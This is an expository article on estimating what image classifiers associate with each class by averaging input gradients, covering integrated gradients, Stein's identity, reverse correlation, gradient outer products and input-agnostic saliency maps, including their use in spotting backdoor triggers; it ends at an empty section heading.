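# Estimating what a classifier associates with each output by averaging its gradients over inputs

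## What does it mean to ask which features a classifier associates with an output?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one number for each of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, ship or castle. Engineers collect labelled pictures, the training data, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its classifications mostly match the labels. Because nobody writes the rules for telling a castle from a ship, the engineers have a working program but no description of what it responds to. A classifier that labels castle photographs correctly might be responding to towers, to the grey sky behind them, or to a watermark that one photographer put on all his castle pictures.

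One way to find out is to calculate how an output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then average the results over many inputs to get one picture for each class. The inputs can be random noise or unrelated photographs, so the calculation needs the trained classifier but not its training images. A classifier small enough to work out by hand can illustrate what such a picture could show.

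### A classifier with four pixels

*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses an example with four-pixel pictures and three classes. For each class, the classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias. The arithmetic for a picture with pixel values 56, 231, 24 and 2 is as follows.

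| Class | Weights on the four pixels | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0.0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The slide's score for ship, 61.95, leaves out the bias. The last column gives the class scores, also called logits. Dog has the highest score, so the classifier outputs "dog".

Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total:

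$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The scores in the table are so far apart that dog gets a probability of almost 1. The scores in the lecture's example are closer together, at 3.2 for cat and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. If the picture shows a cat, the classifier has done badly, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −log 0.13, or 2.04. Training lowers the average loss over the training data. After training, one can compute the loss for any label, including a wrong one, and ask which changes to the picture would lower it.

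Asking which features a classifier associates with an output means asking about the input gradient, the vector of rates at which a score or a loss changes as each pixel changes slightly. Because this classifier is linear, the gradient of the dog score is dog's row of weights, (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0), for every picture. Brightening the third pixel by one unit adds 2.1 to the dog score.

The gradient of the loss is a little different, because the probabilities depend on all the scores. For a chosen class, it equals the probability-weighted average of all the rows of weights, minus the chosen class's own row. For the picture in the table, dog has nearly all the probability, so the loss gradient for cat is dog's row minus cat's, (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0). Brightening the first pixel raises the cat score by 0.2, but it also raises the loss for cat by 1.3, because it raises the dog score even more. For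 this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score instead of the probability when making pictures of a class. An optimiser can raise a probability by suppressing the other classes, and the pictures they got by maximising the probability were poor.

A deep network stacks many layers with non-linear steps between them, so its gradient differs from one input to the next, sometimes greatly. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and tracked its output for "barbell". The gradient varied far more from frame to frame than the output did. They note that such gradients look like white noise locally. The gradient at a single input is therefore weak evidence about the network as a whole, which is one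 reason to average gradients over many inputs.

### One picture or a whole class

Someone who has a photograph that the classifier labelled "castle" may want to know which parts of it led to that answer. A saliency map answers this by giving every pixel of the photograph a weight. Someone else may have no photograph at all and want to know what the classifier responds to in the class castle generally. The answer to that is a class estimate, a picture or vector that stands for the class. Simonyan and colleagues made both with one network, trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. For the saliency map they took the gradient of the class score at the photograph and kept, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among its colour channels. For the class they began with a blank image $I$ and altered it to make

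$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

as large as possible, where the second term, with its strength λ, stops the pixel values from growing without limit.

The best-known refinement of the single-photograph approach is integrated gradients, due to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their starting point was a defect of the plain gradient. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Integrated gradients instead adds up gradients on the way from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input $x$. The credit of pixel $i$ is

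$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, and the distance is 2, so the input gets a credit of 1, as it should. In general the credits add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

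For the four-pixel picture and the dog score, with a black baseline, the credits are 84, 300.3, 50.4 and 0. They sum to 434.7, the score minus the bias. The second pixel gets the most credit because it is bright, although the third has the larger weight. With a white baseline (255 everywhere), the credits become −298.5, −31.2, −485.1 and 0, so the second pixel drops from first to third in size. The baseline defines what it means for a feature to be absent, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the usual choice of zero as often pathological. A zero baseline mixes up a pixel's importance with its distance from black, and the path from it starts with images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. The same concern applies to gradients taken at random noise.

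Integrated gradients does average gradients, then, but along a path that ends at one particular input. Other methods average more widely and keep the same anchor. SmoothGrad takes the mean gradient over many slightly noisy copies of one photograph. Expected Gradients, as *FRInGe* (2026) explains, repeats integrated gradients from many baselines, usually drawn from the data, so as to depend less on any one of them. To estimate a class, one has to let go of the anchor:

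$$\bar g_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\nabla_x S_c(x)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the probing distribution, the collection of inputs at which one takes the gradients. The aim is not to explain any single one of these inputs. A method may use the loss instead of the score. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) average loss gradients in this way to build the "input-agnostic" saliency maps in *Rethinking interpretation*, where they also argue that maps of single inputs can mislead.

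The four-pixel classifier's gradient is the same at every input, so the average is dog's row of weights for any $Q$. Such a row, arranged as an image, is a template for the class, and it can look odd even in this simplest case. Johnson (2022) shows students a linear classifier whose template for horse has two heads, because one template has to match several kinds of horse picture. The template accurately shows that classifier's weights, although no photograph of a horse looks like it.

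An explanation of a class and an explanation of a single case cannot replace each other. Samek and colleagues point out that a prototype of a class is little help with a case near the decision boundary, where one wants to know what counted for and against. A class-level explanation can also be made from real images, if they are available. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) explains predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by listing the verbal concepts that an image activates. For a class-level explanation, it averages the concepts over nine images of the class. For the cardinal, a bird, it finds a red head with a red crest. This procedure is sensible, but it requires images of each class.

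### Three meanings of "feature"

In the literature, "feature" can mean a pattern that raises a classifier's score for a class, a pattern that predicts the label in real pictures, or something a person would recognise, such as a tail or a turret. One pattern often fits all three meanings, so they are easy to confuse.

A pattern can raise a classifier's score for a class without predicting that class in real pictures. Akhtar and Jalwana trained VGG-16 models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier output a chosen class whenever a trigger appears in the picture. In one model, a Nike sign triggered the output "castle". The sign is recognisable and decisively changes the output, but it does not predict whether a real picture shows a castle. A classifier can also ignore a pattern that does predict the label. Dog's weight on the fourth pixel is zero, so that classifier would ignore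 brightness there even if nearly all real dog pictures were bright at that pixel. No gradient of the dog score would reveal the pattern.

More surprisingly, a pattern that people can't see can raise the score and predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function of the input that returns a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the true label. For each training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they picked a random target class, changed the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A person might see a dog labelled "ship". A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of unaltered test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original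 data. The labels had little to do with anything a person could see, so the new classifier must have learned mostly from the faint changes.

If that is correct, a faithful estimate of what a classifier associates with a class may not look like the class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers rely on such patterns, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. They also conclude that methods which make explanations look more like natural images hide some of what the classifier uses.

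Researchers dispute how far the finding extends. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that sturdier cues that had leaked faintly into the altered pictures could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested the invisible patterns in other kinds of learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, a network trained with labels on such patterns reached about 65% of the accuracy it reached on raw images. With contrastive learning, which trains without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, the figure was 7%. The researchers regard the patterns as shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. This matters less for a class estimate, because the classifier in question was trained with labels and does use the shortcuts.

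More seriously, some patterns raise the score in only one classifier. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for small input changes that would fool one classifier while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still gave the original answer. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time. Changes made in the standard way fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's changes learned almost nothing about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial patterns predict labels.

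Both sorts exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose telling them apart by checking whether copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting points, react to the same change. On CIFAR-10, the smallest successful changes often exploited quirks of one model, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data. They warn that there is no sharp line between the two, but the check is still practical for class estimates too. A gradient measures only how a classifier's score changes with its input, so showing that the same pattern predicts labels, or means anything to a person, requires evidence from outside that classifier.

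### Estimating a class without the training data

Three kinds of methods produce a class estimate. Gradient averaging computes the gradient at many probing inputs and averages the results. Feature visualisation repeatedly adjusts an artificial input to increase a chosen score, as Simonyan and colleagues did with their blank image. Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct inputs typical of a class, or the training examples themselves.

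Methods can be "data-free" to different degrees. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) performs feature visualisation by adjusting a text prompt instead of pixels. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, generates images from the prompt, and the procedure searches for wording whose images strongly activate the class. This requires none of the classifier's training data, but the generator was itself trained on a large number of images.

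People lack the training data for ordinary reasons. A hospital may be allowed to share a classifier for scans but not its patients' scans. Many users download a model as a set of weights, without the training images. These users also have the most reason to inspect the model, because a stranger may have planted a trigger in it. A classifier with a planted trigger behaves normally on every clean picture the user tries, and a saliency map of a clean picture can't reveal the trigger because the picture doesn't contain it.

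## What does an average of gradients measure?

A user who suspects a planted trigger can compute the gradient of a class score at thousands of random inputs and average the results. The average has one number per pixel, so the user can display it as a picture whether or not the picture is meaningful. For the four-pixel classifier, the picture is meaningful because the average is the class's row of weights. Averages for deep networks are harder to interpret, so it helps to start with functions only a little more complicated than a weighted sum.

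### One pattern and an unknown curve

Suppose that an output depends on the input through a single weighted sum:

$$f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$$

Here $w$ is a pattern of weights and $g$ is any smooth curve, such as one that rises steeply and then levels off. By the chain rule, the gradient at $x$ is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. It lies along $w$ at every input, and only its length and sign vary. The average is therefore

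$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)] = \mathbb{E}[g'(w \cdot x)]\; w$$

which is the pattern times a constant. This holds for any probing distribution, and one need not know the curve.

Statisticians call such a function a single-index model. They usually have observations of inputs and outputs but no formula for $f$, and they want to find $w$. Härdle and Stoker's average derivative estimator (1989) finds $w$ by estimating the mean slope. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) reviews this family of methods and when they fail.

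The method fails mainly when the constant is zero. If $g(z) = z^2$, the slope is $2z$, which is negative below zero and positive above it. Over inputs that are symmetric around zero, the slopes cancel and the average is zero, even though the output depends only on $w$. Bruna and Hsu's example is phase retrieval, the problem of reconstructing a signal from measurements that lose its sign.

### Stein's identity

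If the probing inputs are Gaussian noise, there is a way to get the averaged gradient without computing any gradients. For noise with mean $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel, independently, Stein's identity is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}[(x - \mu)\, f(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between the input and the output, divided by the noise variance. One can estimate the covariance by feeding in noise, multiplying each noise pattern by the output it produced, and averaging the products.

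The proof takes two steps. In one dimension, the Gaussian density $p$ has the special property that $p'(x) = -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(x)$. Substituting this and then integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (x-\mu) f(x)\, p(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\, p'(x)\, dx = \int f'(x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero much faster than any reasonable output grows. For a picture, the same argument applies to each pixel with the others held fixed. If the noise is correlated between pixels, the inverse of its covariance matrix replaces $1/\sigma^2$.

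Charles Stein published the identity in 1973 and 1981. Lin, Khan and Schmidt (2019), in *Stein's Lemma for the Reparameterization Trick with Exponential Family Mixtures*, give a version that allows kinks in the function, so it covers networks built from ReLU units. (A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) They also connect it to a theorem that Bonnet published in 1964:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)] = \nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)]$$

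The averaged gradient is the rate at which the classifier's mean output changes as the centre of the noise moves. It is therefore the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose output at each point is the original classifier's mean output over noisy copies of that point.

Smoothing explains why an average can be more informative than a single gradient. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, construct a function that works well as an illustration:

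$$f_n(x) = \tfrac{1}{n}\cos(n^2 x_1) + x_2$$

With $n = 10$, the output never differs from plain $x_2$ by more than 0.1. Yet the slope in $x_1$ swings between −10 and 10, so at most inputs the gradient lies mainly along $x_1$. If one averages over values of $x_1$ spread evenly between −π and π, the swings cancel and the result is (0, 1), which is a good description of what the function does. (The same gap between outputs and gradients lets someone tamper with a model's gradients while hardly changing its answers.)

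Stein's identity breaks down if the output jumps. Suppose the classifier outputs only its decision, 1 for "castle" and 0 for anything else. The gradient of the decision is zero wherever it exists, so its average is zero too. The covariance between the input and the decision is generally not zero, and it still equals the gradient of the smoothed output, so someone who can see only the decisions can still estimate that gradient.

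### Reverse correlation and classification images

Neuroscientists were in this position long before anyone had a deep network to explain, because they can't differentiate a neuron. In reverse correlation, they show an animal random noise images, record when a neuron fires, and average the images that came just before a spike. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of a spike after image $x$, and let the noise have mean zero. Bayes' rule and then Stein's identity give

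$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{spike}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)]} = \frac{\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)]}$$

The spike-triggered average is the averaged gradient of the firing probability, up to a scale factor.

Psychophysicists do the same with people. An observer looks at noise images and says of each one whether it contains, say, a particular shape. The classification image is the average of the "yes" images, often minus the average of the "no" images. If the observer answers "yes" with overall probability $p$, the difference between the two averages is

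$$\frac{\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)]}{p(1-p)}$$

where $f(x)$ is now the probability of a "yes" to image $x$. Subtracting the "no" images changes the contrast of the picture but not its content. The derivation makes no use of the fact that the observer is a person, and researchers have since obtained classification images from neural networks.

The procedure is robust to wrong answers. Reversing a random fifth of the answers shrinks the covariance to 60% of its former size but doesn't change its direction. Bruna and Hsu describe the corresponding result in one-bit compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from measurements that record only a plus or a minus.

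The covariance estimate requires many trials. For a single-index function with $d$ input components and $n$ responses, Bruna and Hsu put its relative squared error at roughly $d/n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, so an experimenter would need many hundreds of thousands of responses for an accurate estimate. A gradient contains far more information than a response. For a single-index function, one nonzero gradient is enough to give the direction of $w$.

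Harrison, Geman and Bienenstock (2004), in *Using Statistics of Natural Images to Facilitate Automatic Receptive Field Analysis*, looked for ways to reduce the number of trials needed. They estimated the gradient of a simulated neuron from blocks of 10, 25 or 50 noisy versions of a 256-pixel image, changed the image in the direction of the estimate, and repeated this 50 times. The search went better, especially with few trials per block, when they allowed only changes along the ten directions in which natural image patches vary most. This restriction relies on outside knowledge about images, and it prevents the search from finding a pattern that lies outside those ten directions.

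Reverse correlation also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek warn in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* that with natural images it returns the wrong pattern even for a neuron that responds to only one pattern. To see how this can happen, let $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The four possible inputs give outputs of 9, 1, 0 and 0. The output's covariances with $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.5 and 2, so reverse correlation weights the two components almost equally. The averaged gradient is (4, 2), which has the correct ratio of two to one.

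Someone with access to a classifier's gradients can therefore average them over photographs, textures or any other inputs, whereas a neuroscientist using reverse correlation has to use Gaussian noise to get a result with a clear meaning. This freedom matters because the choice of inputs can change the result.

### A function with two detectors

The single-index model is too simple for a deep network, which has many patterns to detect. The following function has two:

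$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(3x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The slope in $x_1$ is 3 if $x_1$ is positive and zero otherwise, so its average is three times the share of probing inputs with a positive $x_1$. Under standard normal noise, each detector is active on half the inputs, and the averaged gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Stein's identity gives the same numbers. The covariance of $x_1$ with the output is three times the mean of a quantity that equals $x_1^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and zero otherwise. That mean is 1/2, so the covariance is 1.5.

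The next table shows what happens if one changes the noise in $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone.

| Mean of $x_1$ | Standard deviation of $x_1$ | Inputs with positive $x_1$ | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | (1.5, 0.5) |
| −2 | 1 | 2.3% | (0.07, 0.5) |
| −2 | 4 | 31% | (0.93, 0.5) |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | (2.93, 0.5) |

The function is the same in every row, but $x_1$ seems three times as important as $x_2$ in the first row and about a seventh as important in the second. Each average correctly describes how the function responds around the inputs it was taken over, but no average describes the function irrespective of inputs. xcorr's *Reverse correlation*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, makes the same point about neurons, whose measured patterns seem to change when experimenters switch from artificial to natural images. A fixed nonlinear function would also produce this change,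 which researchers have often explained as an adaptation to natural images.

The second row shows how a user looking for a trigger could miss it. Suppose $x_1$ measures how strongly the trigger is present. The trigger detector is the stronger of the two, but it is inactive for 98% of the probing inputs, so it contributes almost nothing to the average. An average over random inputs is likely to show a trigger only if some of those inputs partly activate its detector.

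Averaging also combines patterns that the classifier detects separately. The plain weighted sum $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ has an averaged gradient of (1.5, 0.5), the same as the function with two detectors has under standard noise. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the classifier has one detector for a combined pattern or separate detectors for its parts. The two heads of Johnson's horse were in the classifier's weights, but with a deep network, an average could show a two-headed horse even if one set of units responds to horses facing left and another to horses facing right.

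Worse, the average gradient can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. For example, $f(x) = |x_1|$ has slope +1 for positive $x_1$ and −1 for negative $x_1$, so its average gradient under standard noise is zero. An edge detector that responds regardless of which side is darker has the same symmetry, as do the complex cells of the visual cortex.

Moving the centre of the noise helps here. The averaged gradient of $|x_1|$ is 0.68 with a mean of 1 and −0.68 with a mean of −1. xcorr describes a 1978 experiment by Movshon and colleagues that used the same principle. They kept one line on the screen as an anchor while testing a complex cell with another, to measure a profile that the cell's symmetry would otherwise have hidden. But the anchor determines the sign of the result, so a picture made this way shows only what would raise the output from that starting point.

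### Averaging products of gradients

Symmetric features vanish because gradients of opposite sign cancel. One can prevent this by multiplying each gradient by itself before averaging. The result is the average gradient outer product:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x)\, \nabla f(x)^\top\right]$$

This is a square matrix with a row and a column for every pixel. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the mean of the slope in pixel $i$ times the slope in pixel $j$. For $f(x) = |x_1|$ with two inputs, the gradient is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and both give the same product:

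$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 0), so the matrix recovers the feature that the plain average lost. For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top M v$ is the mean squared slope of the function in that direction. The top eigenvector is therefore the direction in which small input changes have the largest mean-square effect.

For the function with two detectors and standard noise, the matrix is

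$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues of about 4.64 and 0.36. Two eigenvalues above zero mean that the output varies in two independent directions, which rules out a single combined detector. The eigenvectors are roughly (0.98, 0.18) and (−0.18, 0.98), so they don't coincide with the detectors. What the matrix identifies is the plane that contains the patterns. Bruna and Hsu show that this works generally: under weak assumptions, which don't include Gaussian inputs, the matrix captures every direction that the function depends on.

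Older remedies use second-order statistics. Spike-triggered covariance compares the variation among images that cause spikes with the variation among all images. Sharpee and colleagues explain that it can find several patterns where reverse correlation finds one, but again only with Gaussian inputs. A related method, principal Hessian directions, averages second derivatives instead of gradients. It works for $z^2$ but fails for $z^3 - 3z$ under standard noise, where the average slope and average curvature are both zero. The outer product works for both curves, since a squared slope averages to zero only if the slope is zero almost everywhere.

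Estimating the matrix from data alone is hard because it requires estimating the gradients first. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, use Stein's identity to estimate smoothed gradients from input-output pairs, and recover all the relevant directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) contains a similar guarantee for gradients taken from a fitted model. With a trained classifier, one can compute the gradients directly, although the full matrix for a 224-by-224 colour image would have about 22.7 billion entries.

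As a class estimate, the matrix has two drawbacks. It loses the sign, since $f$ and $-f$ have the same matrix. It can therefore show that a pattern matters to the castle score, but not whether the pattern raises or lowers it. The matrix also preserves the rapid swings that a plain average removes, because squaring the gradients stops them from cancelling. For Tansley and colleagues' function with $n = 10$, the entry for $x_1$ is 50 and the entry for $x_2$ is 1, although $x_1$ barely affects the output.

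### Does the matrix match the network's weights?

Averaged gradients may reveal something about how a network works inside. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) compared $M$ with $W_1^\top W_1$, where $W_1$ holds the weights of a network's first layer. This matrix describes which combinations of pixels the first layer amplifies. For four networks trained on photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices ranged from 0.970, for a network that detects neckties, to 0.998, for one that detects smiles. On 121 tasks with tabular data, where the first layer's weights started near zero, the median correlations were above 0.85.

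The matrix could also reveal a shortcut. A network trained to detect lipstick classified 90.79% of test photographs correctly, but the diagonal of $M$, which gives the mean squared slope for each pixel, was largest around the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.66 points when Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave everyone the same lips, but by 27.22 points when they replaced the eyes instead.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues average the gradients over the training data, so their results don't show that random noise would work as well. One of their theorems assumes Gaussian inputs, but it also assumes that every layer after the first has random weights and, in the limit, infinite width. These conditions are very different from those in a trained classifier.

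Some resemblance between the matrices is inevitable. By the chain rule, every gradient is $W_1^\top v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is the gradient with respect to the first layer's weighted sums. It follows that

$$M = W_1^\top\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(x)\, v(x)^\top\right] W_1$$

A gradient can't contain a pattern that the first layer ignores. We still need to explain why the middle factor distorts the picture so little, although later work shows that it sometimes distorts it a lot.

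In deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs or other non-linear steps, the relation is exact but depends on depth. Tansley and colleagues prove that with $L$ layers, $W_1^\top W_1$ equals $M^{1/L}$ throughout an idealised form of training if the layers start balanced in size. If they don't, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, makes the two matrices converge over time.

With non-linear steps, the relation can fail even for a perfect network. Tansley and colleagues' counterexample is $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is the function with two detectors without the factor of 3. The weights are 1 for each input, so $W_1^\top W_1$ is the identity matrix, while

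$$M = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

No power of $M$ is proportional to the identity. Adding a third unit that responds to $x_1 + x_2$ but does not affect the output makes the match exact. The gradients depend only on the function the network computes, whereas the weights also depend on how the network computes it.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which gradients averaged over the training distribution did not match the trained weights. A small network was trained to compute $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. About one in 100,000 training inputs was a random combination of 0, 1 and 2, and the rest were (1, 1, 0, 0). At (1, 1, 0, 0) the gradient of $x_3x_4$ is zero, because $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both zero. The average therefore pointed to $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the trained weights were mostly on $x_3$ and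 $x_4$. The cosine similarity between the gradient and weight matrices, which is 1 for a perfect match, was below 0.068. If one averaged over the random combinations alone, the gradient matrix entries for $x_3$ and $x_4$ would be 2,500 times those for $x_1$ and $x_2$, so this artificial distribution would have reflected the weights better than the training distribution did.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose a replacement for $M$ that multiplies loss gradients by the layer's inputs. It reached a similarity of 0.994 in the same test, and it must match the weights wherever training with weight decay has converged. But it requires the training examples and their labels, so someone who has only the classifier cannot use it.

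Researchers have not settled how often the original match holds in practice. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, associate it with small starting weights, which leave less of the random initial pattern in the trained layer. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, studies the weaker condition that the two matrices share their eigenvectors, and concludes that even this depends on the layer and the scale and is not "a universal consequence of training". High correlations with the weights are good evidence for the networks in which researchers have measured them, but they don't establish a general rule.

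### Scores, probabilities and losses

So far $f$ could be any output. For a classifier with several classes, it matters whether one averages the gradient of a score, a probability or a loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a class $t$ has the same form as for the four-pixel classifier, with the gradients of the scores in place of the rows of weights:

$$\nabla \ell_t = \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k - \nabla S_t = -\sum_{k \neq t} P_k\,(\nabla S_t - \nabla S_k)$$

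In the second form, each bracket is the direction that raises the score of class $t$ relative to one rival, weighted by that rival's probability. The weights add up to $1 - P_t$. If the classifier already assigns 99% probability to class $t$ for an input, the weights total only 0.01, and the input contributes little to the average.

The probability gradient also behaves differently, because $\nabla P_t = -P_t \nabla \ell_t$. With only two classes, all the gradients are multiples of $\nabla S_t - \nabla S_k$. The following table lists these multiples, with the sign of the loss gradient reversed so that it points towards the class.

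| Probability of class $t$ at the input | Difference of scores | Loss, sign reversed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Averaging the gradients of score differences weights all inputs equally. Averaging loss gradients gives more weight to inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes. By Stein's identity, a classification image estimates the average gradient of the probability, so it depends mostly on borderline inputs.

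The effect on an average can be large. Suppose a two-class classifier gives class $t$ a probability of 0.99 on 90 inputs and 0.01 on another ten. In the loss average, the 90 inputs have a combined weight of 0.9 and the ten have 9.9, so a tenth of the inputs has 92% of the weight.

The loss average weights each rival class by its probability, so the choice of inputs also determines which classes are compared. If a classifier classifies every noise image as a jellyfish, averaging its loss gradients for "castle" over these images shows what separates castles from jellyfish. Averaging over photographs of houses would instead show what separates castles from houses.

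## How does input-agnostic saliency mapping build a picture of a class?

Akhtar and Jalwana's method computes the mean loss gradient over a batch of inputs, uses it to change the inputs, and repeats both steps on the changed inputs hundreds of times. The accumulated pattern of changes is the picture of the class. The method began as a way to fool classifiers and still has the structure of an attack.

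### From fooling a classifier to explaining it

Most adversarial perturbations, the small changes that fool a classifier, look like noise and work for only one picture. A universal perturbation works on most pictures, and a targeted one makes the classifier output a class the attacker chose. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues argued that a perturbation with both properties would describe the classifier. A perturbation for one picture depends on the peculiarities of that picture, and an untargeted universal one pushes pictures into whichever classes are easiest to reach. But a pattern that turns many unrelated photographs into "nail" has to contain something the classifier uses as evidence of nails. This is a good reason to expect the pattern to raise the score for nails, but not to expect a person to recognise a nail in it.

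To find such a pattern, Jalwana and colleagues used 256 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs whose training set the classifiers had learned from. Each iteration used 32 inputs: a fixed "seed" image $d$ and 31 others, $x_i$, drawn at random. They combined the gradients of the loss for the target class $t$ as follows:

$$g = \frac{1}{2}\nabla \ell_t(d) + \frac{\xi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{31}\sum_{i=1}^{31} \nabla \ell_t(x_i)$$

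Here $\xi$ is the length of the seed's gradient divided by the average length of the others. Because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, the seed has at least as much influence as the other 31 images combined. Different seeds produced different pictures of the same class, as the researchers wanted, but this also means that each picture in this version was still anchored to its seed.

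The iterations stopped when the mean probability of the target class reached 0.8. Jalwana and colleagues then refined the pattern. They fed the pattern itself into the classifier's convolutional layers, averaged the activations into a coarse grid, and separated strong cells from weak ones with a standard thresholding method. They multiplied the pattern by 5 where the cells were strong and by 0 elsewhere, and repeated the refinement every 50 iterations up to 300. For VGG-16 and three other classifiers, the researchers could match shapes in the results to the target classes.

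In one experiment, Jalwana and colleagues covered the same 64-by-64 region of every input with a uniform patch. The shapes for "centipede" gathered near the patch, because the gradients at different inputs agreed more closely there. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifier has a coherent representation of a centipede wherever it appears in an image. The experiment also shows that a shape's position in a class estimate depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the classifier.

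The shapes are weaker evidence than the researchers suggested against the view that classifiers process images very differently from people. The researchers associate this view with Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed that classifiers use patterns invisible to people in addition to visible ones. Finding visible patterns doesn't contradict that claim, especially after a refinement step has deleted much of the pattern.

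*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) kept the explanation procedure and added an attack that turns pictures of one class into another while trying not to affect the remaining classes. The 2023 method dropped the seed and changed most of the settings.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed image | Yes | No |
| Inputs per iteration | 32 | 128 |
| Maximum length (norm) of the pattern | 10 | 30 |
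| Iterations | Until the mean probability is 0.8, then up to 300 with refinements | 650, done twice |
| Refinement | Multiply by 5 or 0 | 150 iterations of optimisation |

### Do single-image maps ignore the classifier?

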